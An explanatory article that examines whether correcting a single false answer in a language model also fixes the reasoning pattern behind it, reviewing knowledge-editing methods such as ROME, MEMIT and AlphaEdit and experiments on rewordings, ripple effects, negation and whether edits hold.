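# Does correcting one false belief in a language model fix the reasoning pattern that produced it?

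## What is the difference between a false belief and the pattern behind it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Some of that text is false. Developers can correct a false statement by training the model further on the right answer or by altering selected parts of the network, and users can tell the model in the conversation that it was wrong. Each of these corrections is meant to fix one statement. But the statement may have come from a reasoning pattern that produces other false statements too, and the correction may or may not change that pattern.

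Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney because it tends to name a country's most famous city whenever a question asks for a capital. This example is invented, and current models correctly answer Canberra, but some older and smaller models do show something close to this habit. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) tested 18 open models on the opening "The capital of … is" for 42 countries and US states whose largest city is not the capital, such as Illinois. A network computes its answer in a series of layers, and the paper measured whether the model favoured the capital or the largest city at each layer. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the largest city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest model, favoured the capital throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured the largest city in its middle layers and then switched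 to the capital, which shows that a model can end on the right answer after favouring the wrong one in earlier layers.

The famous-city habit is a reasoning pattern, meaning a rule, heuristic or computation that a model applies to a family of inputs, whether or not the model can state it. *Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a pattern more precisely for elementary logic, as a template with placeholders. Two problems share a pattern when they fill the same template with different content. The famous-city habit can also be written as a template, "the capital of X is the most famous city of X", with Australia as one value of X.

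Calling the Sydney answer a "belief" requires only a minimal definition of the word. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked directly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a slightly stricter definition that requires an observer to be able to infer a single degree of belief from some of the model's outputs and use it to predict the model's answers to new prompts. They find that this describes highly capable models well. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a correct answer about the capital of France does not show whether anything inside the model is a belief in a fuller sense.

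A belief in the thin sense has a single content that is true or false, whereas a pattern gives right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. Even a bad pattern may be right surprisingly often. Naming a country's most famous city gives the correct capital for France, Japan and Egypt. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested a similar, crude rule that picks, from a list of suitable answers, the word that most often appears in the same documents as the subject. The rule got about 60 percent of a standard set of facts right, as many as GPT-J 6B, the largest model in that comparison.

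A correct answer can therefore come from a bad pattern. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) inspected 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right and judged that 510 of the answers probably came from such heuristics.

### The means of correction

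A model's weights are numbers set during training, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The capital of Australia isn't stored in a separate place, and weights that help the model name it also help it answer other questions.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a chosen set of examples. Here the examples might be a few sentences stating that Australia's capital is Canberra, and the training adjusts the weights until the model gives that answer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices, whose products the model adds to those weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with two matrices of width 8 adjusts 65,536. Knowledge editing means changing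 a trained model's answer about a chosen fact without full retraining. Some editing methods use fine-tuning, and others calculate the change to the weights directly.

Feedback in the conversation does not change the model's weights. The sentence "No, it's Canberra" becomes part of the prompt, the text from which the model predicts its next words, but the model can still give the answer stored in its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested this by putting false capitals into prompts, such as London for Poland. The more often the country and the substituted city occur in training text, the more likely models were to give the memorised answer anyway. The feedback also disappears when the conversation ends, unless the software around the model saves it and inserts it into later prompts.

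### What a correction might change

Suppose one of these methods has worked, and the model now answers "Canberra" to the original question. Three other groups of answers might have changed along with it:

- Rewordings of the same question, such as "Which city is Australia's capital?"
- Logical consequences, which are other statements that must change if the corrected fact is true. Where does Australia's parliament sit? Given that it sits in the capital, the answer has to move from Sydney to Canberra.
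- Same-pattern cases, which are logically independent questions on which the same habit operates. The capital of Turkey is Ankara and the habit yields Istanbul. For Nigeria it yields Lagos instead of Abuja, and for Switzerland Zurich instead of Bern.

A model that learns a fact in one wording may fail to recall it in another, and this can depend heavily on what the model learned earlier. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained the small model Pythia-410M on invented countries and capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". It then completed that wording correctly for 99.5 percent of the facts. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", it got none right, even after four times as much training. A second model first practised on other facts in five different wordings, then received identical training on the new facts. It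 scored 97.7 percent on the list entry, although neither model had seen that form in training.

A model can learn a fact and still get its consequences wrong. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on invented pairs of facts, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion. After training on plain statements of the facts, Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly. On questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it was right 38.8 percent of the time. The 70B model, trained with LoRA, scored 35.0 percent. The models had mostly learned which words go together. They gave the city's name about the same probability after "the capital is" as after "the capital is not". When the training text conveyed the same facts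 indirectly, the two scores rose to 92.5 and 91.2 percent.

Both experiments taught new facts about made-up places. Replacing a wrong answer that a model already gives may well be harder. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) notes that almost all evaluations of editing methods test whether they can turn true answers into false ones, and that earlier work found it easier to insert a falsehood than to correct a mistake.

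A correction about Australia's capital can pass every test on rewordings and consequences without changing the model's answer about Turkey. Suppose a model has a habit of naming a country's most famous city as its capital, plus a list of exceptions with one entry, "Australia: Canberra", which it consults for every question about Australia. This model handles any rewording, and it places the parliament and the foreign embassies in Canberra. But it still names Istanbul, Lagos and Zurich as the capitals of Turkey, Nigeria and Switzerland. Its answers about Australia can all be correct while these errors remain, because no fact about Australia entails anything about Turkey's capital.

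A careful person who learned that Canberra is Australia's capital might start to doubt that Istanbul is Turkey's, and reasonably so, since one failure of a method is some evidence against it. But that person has drawn a conclusion about how they reached their earlier answer, which ordinary fine-tuning on a sentence about Canberra does not require a model to do. The fine-tuning might still weaken the habit as a side effect, so its effect has to be measured. In an experiment of roughly this kind, Kang and Choi fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on a set of facts after removing those that frequent word pairings already favour. The model learned more of the rare facts in the training set than a model trained on a set thinned at random, but the two did about equally well on facts they had not seen in that training. This is one experiment on a model that is now old, but it shows that a model can improve more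 on corrected cases than on others that follow the same pattern.

### Where one wrong answer can come from

Whether that gap matters depends on what produced the error. "Sydney" could have at least five different sources.

| Source | How it could produce "Sydney" | Is correcting the fact the full remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The training text never gave the capital, and the model guesses | Yes, for this fact |
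| Wrong stored association | The training text repeated the false sentence, and the model memorised it | Yes |
| Faulty heuristic | The model names the most famous city | No |
| Faulty inference rule | "Every capital hosts foreign diplomats; Sydney hosts foreign diplomats; so Sydney is the capital" | No |
| Misleading cue in the prompt | The question mentions the Opera House | No, the model may already have the fact |

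The simplest case is a false belief that is just one wrong stored association. Correcting that association, along with its rewordings and consequences, leaves nothing else to fix.

Missing knowledge is nearly as clean a case, except that the model has to fill the gap with a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would lead models to produce errors even if the training data contained none. A model that guesses when it lacks a fact will keep guessing elsewhere after someone supplies the fact about Canberra. Its guesses may also be systematic. Saynova and colleagues asked three models about invented subjects, which the models could not have memorised. For each model, they still collected more than 8,000 question-answer pairs in which the answer stayed among the model's top three across at least five rewordings and matched a known surface cue,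 such as the sound of a name. In such cases the model both lacks the fact and relies on a faulty heuristic, and supplying the fact fixes only the first problem.

Lei and colleagues give a medical example of a faulty inference rule. A model may correctly encode that a brain aneurysm will show up on a CT scan as bleeding or swelling, but still infer that a patient without bleeding has no aneurysm, ignoring the possibility of swelling. Even after being told the truth about this patient, the model can still make the same mistake about the next one.

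A misleading cue can cause an error even when all the needed information is available. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) discusses the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The short distance is the misleading cue, and no missing fact about car washes explains the answer.

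The same work gives some idea of how often a model answers wrongly despite having the relevant facts right. It put 2,925 questions to versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each asking which of two similar scientists fitted a description. It also asked separately about two facts that determine the answer. Depending on the model and its settings, the model got both facts right when asked separately in between 36 and 80 percent of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. It got both facts wrong in at most 5.5 percent of those cases. The questions were designed to be confusing, so these percentages do not apply to errors in general.

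Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from narrower associations, between a person and a particular award or institution. The pattern that seems obvious can therefore be wrong, and "it names the famous city" would also be a guess until somebody tested it.

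Rewording a question separates some sources of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ask the same question in about ten equivalent wordings. If any wording gets the right answer, the model has usable knowledge but applies it inconsistently, and changing the prompt often helps. If none does, the model probably needs new information or retraining. When the researchers re-evaluated 14 published methods, the remedies worked far better on the inconsistent errors.

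### Repairing errors one report at a time

Generality is how well a correction carries over to other cases of the same pattern. A correction about Australia's capital generalizes in this sense if the model then also gets the capitals of Turkey, Nigeria and Switzerland right. Locality is how well the correction preserves what the model already did correctly. A fix that taught the model never to name a country's most famous city as its capital would help with Turkey, but it would also make the model name Lyon as the capital of France. Much of the editing literature uses "generalization" for rewordings and consequences of the corrected fact, so a high generalization score may not show whether the model gets other cases of the pattern right.

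Many developers learn of errors from user reports. Suppose a user reports that a model named Sydney as Australia's capital. An engineer corrects the error, asks the question again in a few wordings, sees Canberra each time and closes the report. This is enough if the error came from a wrong stored association, and a broader intervention would only have put correct answers at risk. But the same checks would pass if the error came from a reasoning habit, which the correction would leave intact.

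The remaining errors are also likely to involve facts that few people ask about. For 38 percent of the facts that GPT-J 6B got wrong in Kang and Choi's tests, it had chosen a word that appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. The figure was 95 percent for facts whose right answer appeared least often with the subject. Users ask about such facts less often and are less likely to notice a wrong answer, so they will tend to report errors last where the pattern causes the largest share of them. Correcting capitals one at a time would eventually work, because there are only about 200 countries. But the rule that turns "no bleeding" into "no aneurysm" applies to any statement of the same form, so individual corrections could never cover every case.

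## Does editing a fact change what the model infers from it?

Even when an error comes from a single wrong association, correcting the fact also has to change what the model says about its logical consequences. For example, correcting the model about Australia's capital should also correct where it says the country's parliament sits. Methods that write a fact directly into the weights mostly fail at this. The edited model can state the new fact but gets many of its consequences wrong. Training the model on questions that require the new fact has worked much better in tests so far.

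### Writing a fact into the weights

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which several later editing methods build on. ROME works on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention block adds information from earlier words to that vector, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on the vector alone.

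To find out which of these blocks matter for recalling facts, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements and scrambled the subject's name in each, such as "the Space Needle". This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original internal vectors one at a time. Restoring the one in layer 15 at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came through feed-forward blocks in the middle layers.

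ROME treats part of one such block as a memory. The part is a matrix W, a grid of weights. Multiplying W by one vector, the key, gives another vector, the value. The key represents the subject, such as Australia, and the value carries what the model recalls about it. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averages the vectors that reach W at the end of the name. This average is the key k.
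2. Find the new value. ROME searches for a vector v that, in place of the block's usual output, makes the model complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Australia is a" close to what they were.
3. Change W so that it returns v for k and disturbs other memories as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

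The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the block normally receives. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column multiplied by a row.

Under the same formula, the edit changes the block's output for any key q by (v − Wk) multiplied by (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). This factor is 1 when q equals k and close to 0 when they have little in common. The edit therefore spreads according to how similar the keys are, and nothing in the calculation represents what follows from the new fact. A question that mentions Canberra but not Australia produces a different key, so the edit may hardly affect it.

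ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of edits at once with a method called MEMIT. Its change to a matrix is

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys of all the new facts, the columns of R are the gaps between the desired and current values, and C is again a summary of the old keys, scaled to set how strongly MEMIT protects them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference between the two objectives: ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7 percent of the facts. When ROME made the same edits one after another, the figure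 was 21.0 percent.

Both methods let each edit disturb old memories slightly, and the disturbances add up. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent these disturbances. It stacks the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and computes a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. It then allows only changes of the form ΔP to the weights W. Since (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, the outputs for all those facts should stay exactly the same. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 percent on the edited facts, against 65.7 percent for MEMIT.

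The protection is only approximate. Almost every direction in the space of keys is used at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats directions that the sampled facts barely use as free. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting disturbance in Llama 3 8B and found that it grows with the number of edits and often exceeds MEMIT's.

### What should change along with the fact

These editors store a new answer and protect old ones. Early evaluations tested the same two things by asking for the edited fact in a few wordings and checking that unrelated answers had survived. Cohen, Biran and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that these evaluations tested too little. They called the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects" and built a test of them, RippleEdits, from the public database Wikidata.

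RippleEdits has three groups of edits: 2,000 facts that had recently entered the database, 1,000 randomly chosen facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. In the last two groups, a false answer of the same type replaces the true one, such as London instead of Paris as the capital of France. The researchers counted only successful edits and only follow-up questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. A low score therefore means the model failed to connect the new fact with what it already knew.

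The table illustrates the six categories of questions with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are percentages for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL.

| Category | Example of what should hold after the edit | Random facts | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 58.4 | 6.7 |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is now Carminowe's | 30.5 | 45.2 |
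| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Carminowe as a sibling | 49.8 | 21.2 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 20.0 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person | 36.2 | 24.3 |

The edit carried over reliably only to another name for the same person, perhaps because the early layers turn both names into similar keys. The preservation scores are based on less than one question per edit on average, so the jump from 20 to 100 may not mean much. The low scores on relation specificity reflect a different problem from the failures of inference. Changing Prince's siblings often gave him the wrong mother as well.

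ROME had similar difficulties. Averaged over the three groups of edits, it scored 26.5 percent on logical generalization and just under 38 percent on each kind of composition. Larger models did better on these tests, but even on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 percent on logical generalization for random facts but only 5.5 percent for popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more of the model's other knowledge depends on them.

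In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5 percent of cases. It declined to answer in 45 percent and made some other error in the rest. The edit had often damaged the old chain of inference without creating a working new one.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On LLaMA, it scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME. The model could often draw the inference when the prompt included the fact, which suggests that the problem was how the edit stored the fact.

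Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of inference in *MQuAKE*. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. Each question combines two to four facts, at least one of which the researchers edited. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if the model answered at least one of them correctly.

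Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of the combined questions correctly. After ROME's edits, it recalled 88.3 percent of the new facts individually but answered only 7.4 percent of the combined questions correctly. With MEMIT, recall rose to 96.2 percent, but accuracy on the combined questions was still only 7.0 percent.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, raised ROME's score to 19.9 percent and MEMIT's to 11.8 percent. This makes sense, because once the model has written "Rishi Sunak", the next step can start from that name. But ROME's score was still about half that of the unedited model.

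### Reasoning models and long series of edits

The RippleEdits and MQuAKE results date from 2023 and come from models that are now old or small. Newer models edited with newer methods recall the edited facts well but still have trouble with the consequences. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, ran AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B with the popular subjects from RippleEdits. The model gave the new answer for 99.2 percent of the edits but scored only 60.5 percent on logical generalization. The researchers had also supplied related facts as additional edits, which made the task easier than it would be for an editor given only the original fact.

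Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering. With the standard editors, they showed the opposite of the benefit that Zhong and colleagues saw from chain-of-thought prompting. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B after editing it with realistic updates, such as a new chief executive for a company. The new office-holders were invented so that they could not have appeared in its training data.

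When Qwen3 answered immediately, it gave the new fact in 90.3 percent of cases after an edit with ROME, 91.2 percent with MEMIT and 96.5 percent with AlphaEdit. When it reasoned first, the figures fell to 5.3, 9.6 and 17.5 percent. Whether or not it reasoned first, it correctly answered less than 5 percent of questions that combined a new fact with older knowledge.

A likely explanation is that the edits were tied to a narrow form of question. Rewording the question lowered ROME's score from 90.3 to 37.7 percent even without any reasoning, and a long chain of steps mentions the subject in many more contexts. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly found that after an edit, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often produced the right next word, then returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned.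 Sometimes it made up a plausible explanation to reconcile the two.

Ren and colleagues also judged the meaning of whole answers, a stricter test than many earlier evaluations used. By that standard, a single ROME edit to this reasoning model succeeded only 36 percent of the time. A model that passes the easier test may still not hold the new belief, and its failure to infer what follows from the edited fact would be one reason to doubt that it does.

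Making many edits in a row can damage the model's reasoning in general. After 10 ROME edits, the same reasoning model lost an average of 2.7 percentage points across a set of mostly mathematical benchmarks. After 100 edits, its accuracy was almost zero. Most other editors that change weights also led to a collapse, but AlphaEdit kept reasoning scores close to those of the original model. Even so, at the end of a long series of AlphaEdit edits, the model gave the new answer for 46 percent of the facts but correctly answered only 7.6 percent of the questions that depended on them.

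Ren and colleagues explain the damage by the uneven way in which a network uses its internal vectors. These vectors vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the vectors by an amount c along a direction, its relative effect is

√n · |c| / σ

where n is the number of sampled inputs and σ measures the total variation along that direction. The same shift can be negligible where σ is large and overwhelming where σ is small. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ was about 40 million times the smallest. For MEMIT and ROME, larger relative effects went with less reliable edits, with rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86. For AlphaEdit there was no significant correlation, which fits its greater stability. The theory assumes that each edit is small and that the directions stay put, and the second assumption breaks down over a long series of edits.

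A simple alternative avoided most of this. The researchers stored each new fact as text and had software insert the relevant ones into the prompt, which protected the weights from damage. The reasoning model then gave the new answer for 90 percent of the facts. It still correctly answered only 45 percent of the questions that depended on them, so putting a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

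Another recent paper, *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026), generates its test questions from rules that software finds in a database. One example changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, then asks for her husband's nationality. The question is based on the rule that spouses typically share a citizenship. That rule has exceptions, so a model that still answers that the husband is British has not made a logical error.

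The benchmark shows a gap of up to 24 percentage points between edited facts and the facts that the rules derive from them. However, the models were versions of GPT-2, and ROME never got more than 7.6 percent of answers exactly right, even on the edited facts. Because the edits themselves failed so often, the gap is weak evidence about how editing a fact affects what the model infers from it.

### Why some consequences follow and others do not

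If an edit spreads through shared weights, it should reach related facts that depend on the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this idea with a measure called GradSim. For any answer, one can calculate its gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how much a small increase in it would raise or lower the probability of that answer. GradSim compares the gradients of two facts:

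GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y))

GradSim is the cosine between the gradients for two related facts. If an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, GradSim compares the gradient for his original citizenship with the gradient for a related fact, such as the language he speaks. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

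The researchers edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, then tested the models on questions from RippleEdits. The models answered questions about a related fact better when its GradSim with the edited fact was higher, with correlations of up to 0.85. The researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same.

Similar gradients don't always mean a logical connection. After the DiCaprio edit, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The positive and negative statements had very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both. Models that learned about the invented city of Copperton similarly ignored "not". The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. When the researchers edited a bilingual model in one language and tested it in the other, GradSim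 was close to zero and the new fact rarely carried over.

These are correlations, and Qin and colleagues say they have not established a cause. Still, the negation result is hard to explain if edits spread by logic. An edit might also affect a same-pattern case, such as the capital of Turkey, if that case happened to rely on similar weights, but only a direct test on such cases can show whether it does.

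Where an editor makes its change may also matter. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, searched GPT-2 Large for the circuits behind its answers, meaning the small parts of the network's computation that account for particular behaviours. They compared a direct question about the language associated with the game developer Crytek with a longer one that required the model to first identify Crytek as the developer of *Crysis 2*. Answering the longer question involved additional components, mostly in the middle and late layers. An editor that targets only the components behind the direct answer can miss these.

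The MCircKE method estimates how much each connection in the network contributes to a multi-step answer and keeps the strongest (4,000 for GPT-2 Large). It then uses LoRA to train only the parts of the network that those connections involve. On MQuAKE questions, GPT-2 Large scored 50.4 percent with MCircKE, 24.1 percent with ordinary LoRA and 15.0 percent with ROME.

On the larger GPT-J, MCircKE scored 59.3 percent and ROME scored 23.2 percent. But CaKE, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on generated multi-step questions, scored 56.3 percent without restricting training to a circuit found this way. Better training data could therefore have produced most of the improvement over ROME. MCircKE also has to start its search from a prompt that chains the relevant facts together, so someone has to anticipate which consequences will matter.

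### Training a model to use the new fact

Gao and colleagues went further in improving the training data. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling is the chief executive of McDonald's. Their method first places this fact in a short background story, like a news report. The model then generates related facts it has already learned, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that require both the new fact and a related one, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"

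A copy of the model that can see the story answers these questions. The model being trained learns to reproduce those answers, usually without seeing the story, so it has to store the new information in its weights. The training uses LoRA and targets either the final answer alone or the reasoning that leads to it.

The table gives the percentage of questions depending on edited facts that Qwen3-32B answered correctly when reasoning step by step. The realistic updates are those with invented office-holders. The counterfactual edits, from MQuAKE, replace true facts with false ones.

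| Method | Realistic updates | Realistic, several new facts needed | Counterfactual edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.9 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 20.8 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 83.5 | 37.5 | 27.1 |
| Story method, direct questions, answers only | 92.0 | 84.4 | 41.8 |
| Story method, multi-step questions, answers only | 94.4 | 99.0 | 43.6 |
| Story method, multi-step questions, with reasoning | 89.8 | 58.3 | 83.0 |

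For realistic updates, the largest gain came from replacing ROME or AlphaEdit with fine-tuning on variously worded direct questions about the new facts. The multi-step questions raised the story method's score by only 2.4 points when one new fact was enough, but by almost 15 points when the model had to combine several. ROME scored higher on those harder questions than on the simpler ones, so guessing probably accounts for part of every score on the harder questions.

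Scores also dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the stories with bare statements of fact. Given a bare statement, the copy of the model that produced the training answers sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted it to accept something that contradicted the real world. A model trained on such reasoning tended to treat the new fact as a temporary assumption.

The method also left most other knowledge alone. On neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 97.0 percent before the realistic updates and 95.4 percent after training on multi-step questions with answers only. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B. Overall, the results show that a change to the weights can carry over to many consequences, although the training covered questions of a similar type.

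Counterfactual edits were harder. After training on final answers only, Qwen3 correctly answered 89.0 percent of the questions that depended on the edited facts when it answered immediately, but only 43.6 percent when it reasoned first. In one case, its reasoning included the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labeled it fictional, and reverted to the original information. Training on both reasoning and answers largely prevented such reversals.

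### Facts the model already had right

In the Thaw example, the model went back to the truth. Hase and colleagues noted that tests of editing mostly replace true answers with false ones. The main part of MQuAKE does so by design, because it includes only chains of facts that GPT-J could already recall. Another common dataset, zsRE, contains true answers, but Fang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B already gave 37 percent of them before any editing, so on those items an editing method gets credit for correcting answers that were already right.

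True corrections may well spread more easily than false ones. "The official language of Japan is Swedish", one of the edits Gao and colleagues discuss, contradicts much of what a model has learned, whereas "Canberra is the capital of Australia" agrees with most of its training text. In the table, the same training gives 94.4 percent for realistic edits and 43.6 percent for counterfactual ones, which is consistent with this, although the two sets of questions also differ in other respects.

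But the older editors still do badly when the edits are true or plausible. RippleEdits includes real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and on these MEMIT scored 21.8 percent for logical generalization with GPT-2 XL, much lower than on the false edits to random facts. ROME and AlphaEdit also did very badly on the realistic updates to Qwen3. Both sets mainly test whether a model can learn something new, rather than correct an error it has learned.

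## Does an edited model hold the new belief or only repeat it?

An editing method adjusts a model until it gives a chosen answer to a chosen prompt, so repeating that prompt afterwards shows little more than that the adjustment worked. Even on Schwitzgebel's thin definition, a belief has to show up consistently, and a model can answer "Canberra" without being consistent. The edit may have only linked "Australia" to "Canberra", making "Canberra" likely after almost any sentence about Australia. That link and a belief about the capital would both complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", so a test has to include questions that they would lead the model to answer differently.

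### Negated and true-or-false questions

Adding the word "not" to a prompt is a simple way to test whether an edited model holds the new belief or only repeats it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, applied nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The researchers had the edited model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing the model to say "is not English" and then leaving "not" out of the test sentence.

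The table shows the percentage of times Llama 3 8B completed the sentence with the word from the edit ("English" in this example) after MEMIT edits.

| Edit | Test prompt | Multi-CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
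| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

If the edits had conveyed the meaning of the sentences, the values in the second and fourth rows would be close to zero. On three of the datasets they are far above zero. After an edit that inserted a denial, the model asserted the denied claim about four times out of five.

On Wiki-Counterfact, however, all nine methods produced the edited word after "not" in only about 4 to 8 percent of cases, so the failure is less universal than the paper's abstract suggests. The main results also don't include an unedited model for comparison, so some of the trouble with "not" may predate the edits. And a model that still treats French as Darrieux's language could truthfully continue "is not" with "English".

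In a second test, which avoided negation, the researchers gave the edited model the full new statement and asked whether it was true or false. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B completed the original sentence with the new answer 93.4 percent of the time but judged only 37.3 percent of the statements correctly. On MQuAKE the figures were 69.9 and 14.9 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the model probably still judged many of the statements by the old fact.

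### Bringing back the old fact

If the old fact is still in the network, the right context may bring it out. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when a suitable prefix is added. They used three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains the old fact. For example, one edit changes the headquarters of the Canadian broadcaster CTV from Toronto to London, and the test prompt opens with a few sentences about Toronto.

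After Llama 3 8B was edited with AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the old one on every plain prompt. The model returned to the old answer in 72.5 percent of cases when a Wikipedia summary came before the prompt, and in 34.5 percent when a question did. With PMET, a related editing method, the Wikipedia figure was 70.3 percent. Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which a prefix had already undone an edit by ROME, MEMIT or an older method, so these figures are not failure rates for edits in general.

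The old answer seems to return through parts of the network that the edit did not change. ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward blocks, but Xie and colleagues found that certain attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, add the old answer back in late layers. Switching off the most prominent of these heads in Llama 3 8B after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent. This did little to establish the new answer, whose average probability rose only from 16.5 to 20.7 percent.

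Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used multiple-choice questions instead. They prompted the model to rely on its own memories and choose between the old answer, the new answer and, in one version, an option for being unsure. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer in a free response but doesn't choose it from the list. In tests of three recent editing methods on Llama 3 8B, the model chose the new answer much less often than the standard success rates would suggest.

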